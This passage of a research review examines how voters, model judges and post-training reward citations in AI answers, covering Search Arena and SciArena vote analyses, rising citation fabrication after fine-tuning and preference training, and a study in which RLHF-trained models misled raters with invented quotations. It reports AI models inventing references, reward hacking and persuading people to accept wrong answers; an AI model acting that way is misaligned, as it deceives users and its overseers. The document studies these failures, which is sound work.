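| Answer length, factual questions only | 0.156 | 53.9% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citing technical sites, such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Citing community sites and blogs | 0.061 | 51.5% |
| Citing social media | 0.057 | 51.4% |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |

Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. Longer answers usually have room for more citations, so a preference for one could produce an apparent preference for the other. But Arena, which runs the site, found in an earlier analysis of 7,000 votes that both effects remained significant when it included them in the same model.

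The preference for more citations was strongest for questions that called for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as debugging. It may not hold for every group of users, since *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer citations.

A model could also win with fewer citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited fewer sources than Gemini 2.5 Flash and ranked well above it. Miroyan and colleagues think that models that reason at length filter out irrelevant pages before answering.

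The researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for a question about current events. In one example, the losing answer to a sports news question cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet's sports pages. The negative coefficient for Wikipedia therefore does not show that users distrust it.

### Supporting and irrelevant citations

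To test whether citation support mattered to users, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request. They downloaded the cited pages and dropped conversations whose pages they could not retrieve, which left 780 conversations and more than 20,000 web documents.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the answers into claim-citation pairs and checked whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The researchers counted the pairs of each kind in every answer and added the counts to the vote model.

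| Kind of claim-citation pair | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.29 | 57.2% |
| Irrelevant | 0.27 | 56.7% |
| Contradicting | Not significant | – |

The paper also gives the first two coefficients to three decimal places, as 0.285 and 0.273. These give chances of 57.1% and 56.8%, a gap of about 0.3 percentage points.

The judge model had no label for partial support, so "irrelevant" would normally have included pages that discussed the right subject without confirming the claim, as well as pages on the wrong subject. When the researchers inspected the pairs labelled irrelevant, they found loosely related sources, invented connections and claims that went slightly beyond the page. A user would have to read the page with some care to notice most of these problems.

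Few users of such systems seem to check the references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform tested. On ChatGPT, where users checked most, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

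The lack of an effect for contradicting pairs is harder to interpret. Users may not have noticed the contradictions, or the study may have had too few such pairs to detect a real penalty.

### How firm the near-equality is

The data are too imprecise to establish that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations", as Miroyan and colleagues conclude. If all 780 conversations had a clear winner and one unit is one standard deviation, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between them would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.2. Ties would make that interval wider. Voters could therefore value supporting citations considerably more than irrelevant ones without the study detecting it. The evidence that answers with more irrelevant citations did not lose votes is much stronger, since the coefficient for irrelevant citations, 0.27,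 is nearly four of these standard errors above zero.

Even with equal coefficients, an extra citation can also affect the score by different amounts depending on whether it is supporting or irrelevant. If two answers each have six supporting pairs and two irrelevant ones, adding a supporting pair to the first answer gives it a lead of 1/13, or 0.08, while adding an irrelevant pair gives it a lead of 1/5, or 0.2. Without further scaling, the irrelevant pair would raise its score about two and a half times as much. This happens because each lead is measured as a proportion of the two answers' combined count of that type of pair. Nobody has tested whether users respond this way.

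Errors by the judge could have made the two coefficients look more alike than they are. If Gemini labelled some supported claims as irrelevant, the coefficient for the irrelevant count would include some of the effect of support. Human experts checked part of Gemini's output, but the paper gives no error rate. In the later audit of Gemini's video citations, the share of claims labelled unsupported varied about threefold depending on the judge.

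The votes were noisy. Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. WebGPT's researchers agreed with their hired raters 74% of the time. Some disagreement is natural because only the user knows what they were looking for. Random votes would push all the coefficients towards zero, so they can't explain why irrelevant citations appeared to help.

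Length might explain part of it, since users liked long answers, and an answer that makes more claims will tend to have more pairs of every kind. The paper does not describe a support analysis that controls for length. Miroyan and colleagues stress that all their results are correlations and call for controlled experiments.

### Experiments that changed the citations

Two experiments mentioned earlier did vary the citations, although they measured trust and not which answer people preferred.

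Ding and colleagues had each participant ask ten questions and rate their trust in the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and the relevant links came from a Google search for the text of the reply. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, so participants cared at least somewhat where the links led. Participants trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one, which suggests that trust alone may not explain the Search Arena preference for more citations.

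In the few replies where participants checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for replies with no citations. Checking may have removed the extra trust that random citations produced, but people who were already suspicious were probably more likely to check.

Li and Aral found that invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones, but their test of validity was mild. They replaced just one reference in seven of the nine answers and kept the text the same. They left the other two answers alone because these already contained invented references from Google. A participant could have clicked on a working link and never found the bad one.

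The two studies may disagree about validity because the links in one were worse than in the other. A link left over from someone else's question can look wrong from its address alone, while one broken link among several is easy to miss. Neither study tested the most common failure in the audits, a real page on the right subject that does not support the claim. An experiment could test this by asking people to choose between two answers, varying only whether the first cites a page that supports its claim or a similar page that lacks it.

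### What a reward model could learn from these votes

Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on the votes, so the consequences for training are an inference. If a reward model learned the same weights, a one-unit lead in supporting pairs would add 0.285 points to an answer's score, and the same lead in irrelevant pairs would add 0.273. Reinforcement learning would then favour whichever kind of pair was easier to produce. Adding supporting pairs would earn more reward per unit of effort only if it took less than about 4% more effort than adding irrelevant ones (0.285 ÷ 0.273 ≈ 1.04).

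An irrelevant citation will often be easier for a model to produce than a supporting one, because any search result will do. To support a claim, the model needs a page that contains it, and may have to search again or weaken the claim to fit the page.

These weights would also penalize a model for removing bad citations. In the James Webb Space Telescope answer described earlier, deleting the two faulty citations would improve citation precision but lower the score.

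The correlation between irrelevant citations and votes could matter even if the citations did not cause the votes, because a reward model learns from correlations. Perhaps users voted for thorough answers that happened to contain more irrelevant citations, and ignored the citations. A reward model trained on those votes could still score answers higher for having more irrelevant citations. Further training with that reward model would then add citations that users did not want.

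The outcome might be less bad for several reasons. A model that copies closely from its search results, as Bing Chat did in 2023, gets supporting citations almost automatically. The gains from adding citations also shrink in the fitted formula. Against a rival with five citations, going from five to ten raises the ratio from 0 to 0.33, but going from ten to fifteen raises it only to 0.5. A real reward model would also take the whole answer as input instead of three counts. If its input included the cited pages, it might learn a preference for support that this small analysis did not detect.

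Developers have a growing supply of such votes. By 29 January 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 183,043 votes on the site, for 19 models. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their dataset to train reward models, possibly combined with direct measures such as whether each citation supports its claim. On their conference poster, they give Olmo 3, an open language model, as an example of a model trained with the data, but they don't specify whether its training used the votes or only the conversations.

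## Scientific answers: how researchers and model judges treat citations

Search Arena's voters were members of the public asking about whatever they liked. Researchers judging answers about science may already know the cited papers, so weak citations could impress them less. Two public datasets contain votes by researchers. Other studies have had language models judge similar comparisons. Developers often use these models in place of human raters because the models cost much less.

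### Two sets of expert votes

The larger dataset comes from SciArena, a website where two models answer the same research question and the user picks the better answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. For each question, the site searches the scientific literature once, gives both models the same 30 passages, and tells them to cite nothing else. It also removes bold type and bullet points so that voters don't reward formatting. A second expert judged 400 of the comparisons and agreed with the first 82% of the time.

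The other dataset is much smaller. In *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 31 PhD-level annotators compared answers from two systems, one built on GPT-4.1 mini and the other on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both systems worked from passages of research papers.

Hou and colleagues' *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* analyses 12,249 votes from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, excluding ties. Voters in both datasets had access to the cited sources.

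### What the researchers preferred

Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that separates general tendencies from the peculiarities of particular groups:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*β*₁Δ*D* + *β*₂Δ*C* + other differences + group adjustments)

Δ*D* is how much more diverse answer A's citations are than B's, and Δ*C* is how many more citations A has. The weights *β* describe the general tendency. On SciArena, the group adjustments let each model, subject and type of question differ from that tendency. They therefore account for the models' strengths, as the Search Arena analysis did.

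The other differences include length and content. Length could have distorted the effect of citations on Search Arena too. Content matters because an answer that covers more material needs more sources. The content measure estimates how much of one answer's meaning is missing from the other.

Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the citations, where *p*ᵢ is the share that go to source *i*:

*D* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

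An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. If it cites each of them three times, it still scores 2, even though it has 12 citations instead of 4. If seven of its ten citations go to one paper and the other three papers get one each, it scores 1.36.

The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points with 95% intervals, when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

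| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| More citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Older sources | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | – |
| Mismatched citations | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| More unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

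Because the model holds diversity constant, the penalty for more citations applies largely to citing the same papers repeatedly. Citing a new paper usually raises both diversity and the count, which have opposite effects, so this result doesn't show that researchers dislike well-referenced answers.

Each effect has the same direction in both datasets, although in each dataset one of the four intervals only just excludes zero. Length had the largest effect on ResearchQA but no clear effect on SciArena.

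The ResearchQA annotators also penalised answers whose citation numbers had no entry in the reference list, or whose list included works the text never cited. A reader can spot these mismatches without opening a source.

None of these features measures whether the cited papers support the claims. An answer could spread its citations evenly over ten papers, match every number to its reference and still misreport all ten. The results are also correlations, so the researchers may have been responding to something else about the answers.

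### Whether researchers rewarded support

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured citation support in a separate analysis of 3,000 SciArena votes. They had OpenAI's o4-mini compare what each answer said about a paper with the text retrieved from that paper. The model labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting, and the researchers merged the last two categories. They then added the counts to a Bradley-Terry model, as Miroyan and colleagues had done for Search Arena.

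Supporting citations had a coefficient of +0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had a coefficient of −0.154. If two answers were otherwise equally likely to win, a one-unit lead in supporting citations would raise an answer's chance of winning to 53.9%, while the same lead in irrelevant or contradicting citations would lower it to 46.2%. Search Arena's users, by contrast, had favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (0.27 against 0.29).

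This difference between the two groups of voters is probably not due to chance. Under the same rough assumptions as for Search Arena, the gap between the two coefficients is 0.31 ± 0.10 on SciArena and 0.02 ± 0.2 on Search Arena. The comparison assumes that a one-unit lead means about the same in both studies.

This is the best evidence from open voting that people can reward answers whose citations support their claims, but it doesn't show that the researchers who voted checked the citations. A model that misunderstands a question may both answer and cite badly, so voters could reject its answer without looking at the sources. Still, some of SciArena's voters probably did notice bad citations. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues read 100 examples in which both answers were poor or a top model had lost, claims that conflicted with the cited papers were one of the five most common kinds of failure.

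The support result also suggests another explanation for the penalty for more citations. Researchers may have disliked irrelevant citations rather than the number of citations, since an answer with many citations has more chances to include an irrelevant one. Hou and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not measure support.

### Why experts and general users might differ

General users favoured answers with more citations, while Hou and colleagues found that researchers favoured answers with fewer. Much of this contrast comes from differences in the statistical analysis. The SciArena paper's simpler analysis, which is closer to Search Arena's, gives the number of citations a slightly positive coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena. Hou and colleagues' negative effect may therefore result from controlling for diversity and content. Applying their model to Search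 Arena's public votes would show whether the effect turns negative there too.

Access to sources cannot by itself explain the gap between 0.039 and 0.209 or the opposite treatment of irrelevant citations, because Search Arena's users could also click on the citations. They may have been less willing to do so.

The number of citations could have mattered less on SciArena because both models start from the same search results. A longer list of sources may be a sign of a more thorough search on Search Arena, but not on SciArena. The shared results explain the penalty for irrelevant citations less well. SciArena has already filtered the papers for relevance to the question, which should make a bad citation harder to notice.

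Expertise is the most natural explanation for that penalty, but the data don't isolate its effect, because SciArena's researchers also had training, asked different kinds of questions and read answers in plain text. Asking general users to vote on the same pairs of SciArena answers would be a much better test.

### Judges that never see the source

Hou and colleagues also had four open models judge the comparisons. Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic is a reward model that picks the better answer instead of scoring each one. The researchers gave the models the question and both answers, but none of the cited papers, and told them to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations".

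The table shows the effects on SciArena in percentage points. Figures in parentheses are not clearly different from zero.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| Longer answer | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| More unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

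All four model judges rewarded diversity about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. Skywork also penalised the number of citations far more heavily. A model trained on Skywork's verdicts might learn to cite many papers only once each, even where a second citation would help the reader.

These preferences did not carry over reliably to ResearchQA, where only Llama and Gemma clearly rewarded diversity and Skywork's penalty for more citations shrank to about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. No judge clearly penalised mismatched citations, although the error was detectable from the answer.

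Hou and colleagues then added errors to the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers without changing the text. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles linked to the wrong papers, would most affect a reader who clicked on a link. But it reduced this likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for just two of the judges.

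The judges also reacted more strongly to an incorrect past year than to a future year, even though a future year is obviously impossible. They detected the changes, but it is unclear whether they were assessing the validity of the references.

Invented references can also sway a model judge. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, added fake citations to answers and checked whether six models changed their verdicts. ChatGPT kept its original verdict only 66% of the time, compared with 91% when it judged unchanged answers twice. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo were 85% and 86%, so the fake citations made almost no difference. Fake books and quotations swayed the judges more than fake web addresses.

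Added citations also sway newer models. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built pairs of answers with the same content and added source titles and citation markers to one of them. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the answer with these additions 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Labels that named a source produced much of the effect, and extra length did not explain it.

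Telling the judges to ignore citations removed this bias but often kept them from preferring the answer with more complete evidence. In a second set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the cited answer omitted a step in its supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Under an instruction to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and mostly called ties otherwise. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time.

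A two-step method worked much better. The judge first rewrote each answer without its citation markers, noting any missing support, and then compared the rewritten versions. The commercial judges chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, at five to six times the cost. Zhao, Wang and Chen caution that part of the judging may happen in the first step, since the judge notes what is missing there.

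Model judges also often disagree with researchers about the overall quality of answers. On a test drawn from SciArena's votes, o3, the best of the models that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tried, agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time. On ResearchQA, a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the annotators 71% of the time. Agreement rose to 74% when Yifei and colleagues also had the judge score the answers against a list of points that a good answer should cover. Human annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time.

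### Judges that do see the source

A judge that is given the source can check whether it supports the claim, but may still judge this poorly. In *RAG-RewardBench*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested 45 reward models with the retrieved documents in the prompt. Skywork-Critic had the best overall score, which is why Hou and colleagues chose it. On pairs that tested citations, it picked the better answer only 68.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best model on those pairs and 50% for guessing.

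These scores reflect more than how well the reward models detect whether citations support the claims, because four commercial models chose the better answer in each pair by rating both answers on clarity, accuracy and several aspects of their citations. Jin and colleagues also chose pairs of answers with fairly similar ratings, which makes the test harder. The reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

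*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains reward models to judge legal answers against the retrieved text. The models are trained on pairs of answers and are meant to favour those that stay within the evidence, or that decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

Even a judge with the right documents can rely on a shortcut. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a document is out of date. The judges had both documents, but they caught fewer cases when the prompt stated that no replacement was on record. That statement was true, but only about the record, and the judges gave it too much weight. A confident sentence beside a citation might similarly influence a judge that is supposed to check the source.

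### What a judge without the source can teach

A judge that sees only the answer can still teach a model some useful habits. It can penalise a citation number that matches no reference, a garbled title or a claim it can identify as false. If it learned what a well-known paper says during training, it may also detect when an answer misreports that paper.

A model judge that does not know what a cited page says must give the same score whether or not the page supports the claim. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 answers look equally well sourced and 80 of them are supported. The judge cannot identify the other 20, so choosing among these answers by its score would leave the rate of support at 80%.

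During training, an answer's appearance may also become a less reliable sign that its citations support its claims, because a model can learn to name sources and vary its citations without reading the sources more carefully. When o4-mini sorted SciArena's citations, it had the text of the cited papers to compare with the answers, but none of Hou and colleagues' four judges had that text.

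## Does post-training itself produce false support? Two experiments

The votes and judges described so far show what training might reward, but finding out what it does to a model requires comparing the same model before and after training. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, did this with published open models and counted the references they invented. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did the training themselves and measured how often people accepted the models' wrong answers.

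Both studies concern post-training, all the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and often further reinforcement learning.

### Questions with and without a real source

Naboulsi published his hypotheses and analysis plan before putting 900 questions to twelve models. A third of the questions concern US federal court cases, a third academic papers and a third medical research. Each subject has 100 questions of each of these kinds:

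- **Known:** the question asks for widely cited work that a good model should remember.
- **Obscure but real:** it asks for work that exists but has only 2 to 49 citations.
- **Unanswerable:** it asks for work that does not exist. Naboulsi searched four databases to make sure that nothing matched.

The twelve models are four successive versions each of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The first is the base model, trained only to predict text. The second adds supervised fine-tuning. The third adds direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The fourth is the final release, which for Tülu 3 adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

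None of the models could search the web, so every reference had to come from their training. Each model answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. Software extracted the citations and looked them up in databases of papers and court cases. A language model with web search then judged the citations the databases did not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and as clean if it cited nothing.

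### Fabrication at each stage

The table gives the share of answers with an invented citation, across all questions and prompts.

| Version | Tülu 3, 8B | Tülu 3, 70B | OLMo 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.4% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.5% | 34.1% |
| After preference training | 51.1% | 40.7% | 49.4% |
| Final release | 52.8% | 40.7% | 48.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate by 20 to 31 percentage points, and preference training raised it by another 12 to 16. The last stage changed it by less than 2 points. Naboulsi's headline figure, a rise from 4.8% to 56.7%, is a statistical model's estimate for the obscure questions only. The raw average over all questions rose from about 7% to 47%.

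Much of the increase came from models citing more often. Base models cited something in only 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 55% to 67% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% to 84% after preference training. Dividing the number of fabricated answers by the number that cited anything gives a different picture:

| Version | Tülu 3, 8B | Tülu 3, 70B | OLMo 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 48% | 62% |
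| After supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 42% | 62% |
| After preference training | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Final release | 65% | 48% | 63% |

On this measure, only the smallest model ended up clearly worse than its base version. Preference training raised the rate by 2 to 6 points, but it also raised the average number of citations in these answers by about a fifth to a quarter. More citations give an answer more chances to include an invented one, which alone could explain the increase. Preference training therefore seems to have made these models cite more without making each citation less reliable. Readers are still worse off, because more answers contain an invented source.

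### Asking for citations

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from using the same models with different prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
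| Change | −8.3 points | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing altogether, so the fall among them does not mean that they were being careful. The fall also did not hold for every base model. One of three models that Naboulsi added later, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. With all fifteen models, the difference between the two changes was 41.5 points, and the rise among post-trained models was almost unchanged.

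A request for citations might also make answers longer, leaving more room for invented references. The experiment tested this with a third prompt, which requested at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of these answers, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations. Length can therefore explain only part of the rise.

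The fourth prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all twelve models, this cut fabrication from 55% to 14% on unanswerable questions and from 29% to 8% on obscure ones, so the models could still hold back after post-training.

### Reward hacking or following instructions

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what that measure is meant to track. Naboulsi hypothesized that preference training rewards answers that look well sourced. If nobody checks the references, an invented one earns as much reward as a real one.

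He predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions, where a source exists but the model probably can't recall it. He meant this to separate the effect of rewards from simple inability, but the prediction failed. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of a fabricated answer by about 2.4. The multiplier for obscure questions was 1.09 times as large as for known ones, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.21, which is consistent with no difference. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction.

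Naboulsi also tested what a careless judge would reward. He built a small model that compared answers by the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author and journal names looked. He trained it on Tülu 3's answers, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, each with one from the base version and one from the final release. The model scored the final release higher 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the model was rewarding the number of citations.

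Naboulsi also concludes that the other features added almost nothing, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. The post-trained answer won 38 of the other 48. The small model did not learn from human preferences, since the study's only human labels are his own checks of citations. The 86% result shows that a judge who counts citations would favour the models that invent more of them. Such a judge is realistic, since Search Arena's voters also favoured answers with more citations, but this doesn't show that the reward used to train these models favoured them too.

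A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that has learned to do what users ask, and has no way to look anything up, will supply two references when asked for two, even if it hasn't learned that invented references earn rewards. Naboulsi accepts that his experiment can't rule this out, since the prompt asking for a longer answer tests for length, not for following instructions. The results by stage fit this explanation well, because the largest increase came from supervised fine-tuning, where models imitate examples and there is no reward to exploit. Following instructions could also explain the fabrications under the plain prompt, because the questions ask for published work.

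However, the two explanations overlap. If raters prefer an answer with the two requested references to one that admits it can't provide them, preference training rewards both following the request and inventing references. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the reward. For example, they could train two copies of one model on the same questions, using raters who look up the references for one copy and raters who don't for the other.

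*Better Call Reward* (2026) set the reward directly, training a legal model to produce superficial features such as many citations. Afterwards, 89.3% of the model's citations were implausible inventions, many of them slightly altered names of landmark cases. A crude reward can produce this result, but a reward model trained on human choices may be harder to exploit.

### How reliable the counts are

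Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to test the checking process, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed with him. In a sample of 150, the process caught 78% of the citations he considered invented, and he agreed with 78% of those it flagged. The percentages in the tables are therefore approximate.

The databases also wrongly confirmed some citations. Naboulsi found that 8 of 20 confirmed citations were invented, so he had the judge re-examine 6,852 confirmed citations, and it rejected 27%. Without this correction, the 47.8-point difference between base and post-trained models would be 33.5 points.

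The judge also became stricter partway through. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of questions and models hardly changed. Naboulsi could not establish the cause. The change would distort the comparisons only if it affected some prompts or training stages more than others. Two tests found no clear sign of this. A third did, mainly for the prompt that encouraged models to admit uncertainty, so the size of the drop under that prompt is less certain. The rise of about 40 points when post-trained models were asked for citations is too large for these problems to explain easily.

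### Invented references and real pages

The study measured whether cited works exist, not whether they support the claims. Naboulsi had planned a separate category for real works that did not support the claim, but the judge had no such verdict to choose and was instructed to ignore support, so real but irrelevant papers passed.

The recent audits found that search assistants mostly cite real pages, but that these pages often don't support the claim. A model working from memory invents a reference because it can't recall a real one, while a search assistant has real pages available but may misread them or cite the wrong one. A title search exposes most invented references, but someone has to read a real page to find out that it lacks the claim.

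The fabrication rates therefore can't be applied to search assistants, but the tendency to cite more after preference training might carry over. A search assistant that has learned to supply sources on request could add loosely related pages when it finds nothing better. Naboulsi suggests repeating the experiment with models that can search.

### Raters with three minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether training made models better at defending wrong answers, including with false or selective evidence, though they did not study citations to web pages. In their main task, the model was given a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and a question about it with two possible answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it, often using quotations.

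They first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to imitate example answers and arguments, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model. One version used a general reward model trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare ordinary chatbots. The other used a reward model trained on judgements from Khan and colleagues' debate study, in which people judged arguments about such passages.

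The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct decision. They could see the passage, but reading all of it would take most people around 15 minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part.

| Measure | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how often raters approved the model's answer | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
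| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In a similar experiment with computer programs, where raters had ten minutes, the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after training.

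The models invented evidence both before and after training, but raters found the trained models' inventions more convincing. In one example, a trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The rater replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In another, the untrained and trained models both quoted a science fiction story to support the wrong answer that its Belphins were aliens, not robots. A rater rejected the untrained model's quotations as irrelevant, but the passages the trained model selected persuaded a rater that the answer was right. These are individual cases, and Wen and colleagues do not count how often false or selective evidence caused a mistake.

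They also trained a model with a reward for correct answers only. Its accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less than with the learned reward models. How much more misleading reinforcement learning made the model therefore depended on the reward.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward models scored the arguments without seeing the passage, so they could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but not whether the passage supported it. The model being trained usually saw only the beginning of the passage. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could often do little except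 guess and argue well for its guess.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened or removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing passages explain why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but they may not fully explain the original result.

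Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human raters often cannot check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention this and presents the setup as standard practice. This is a strong objection to treating the numbers as typical of preference training. A model can become more accurate overall and still be more persuasive when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers after the corrected training.

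The missing passage is less unusual for cited answers, where a reward model may receive an answer and its links but not the pages. Such a model is in much the same position as the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment. GopherCite's reward model, by contrast, received the quote with each claim, and reinforcement learning against it probably raised the share of supported answers. Chandna and colleagues' result also suggests that access to the source matters, but they restored the passage to both models at once, so their result can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward model's access.

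## Training that rewards support directly

The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment scored arguments without access to the passage, so they could not penalise claims that it did not support. Other researchers have given the source to an automatic checker and used the checker's output as the reward. This usually raises the measured rate of support, but it also lets the model earn the reward through new shortcuts, the easiest of which is copying from the source.

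GopherCite's developers moved toward rewarding support directly in 2022 by adding a support rating to their reward model's training. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators separately marked three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences containing facts that were wrong or not supported by the supplied passages, and information missing from the answer. A separate reward model learned to detect each kind.

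Training with the three reward models produced fewer errors of every kind than training on overall preferences. Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark errors, no longer than they took to compare answers, and they agreed with each other more when marking errors. The answers had no citations, however, so this feedback could teach a model to stay within its sources but not to cite the right one.

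### Rewards for citation recall and precision

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced the annotators with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT. The model then received questions with five retrieved passages each, and its answers earned this reward:

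R = 0.2 × [(expected facts included − missing) + (sentences supported − unsupported) + (citations that help − citations that don't)]

The first term comes from a list of facts that a good answer should contain. The second corresponds to citation recall and the third to citation precision. Suppose an answer includes two of three expected facts and has one supported sentence, one unsupported sentence, and three citations, two of which help. Its reward is 0.2 × [1 + 0 + 1] = 0.4.

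Huang and colleagues used the reward to search for good answers one sentence at a time and fine-tuned the model on the best ones. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, crediting each sentence and citation separately. For comparison, they trained another model with the same points added into a single score for the whole answer.

| Questions | Training | Expected facts included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
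|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | Imitation only | 35.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| | Single score | 37.3% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| | Separate rewards | 40.1% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| ELI5 | Imitation only | 12.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| | Single score | 11.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| | Separate rewards | 11.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
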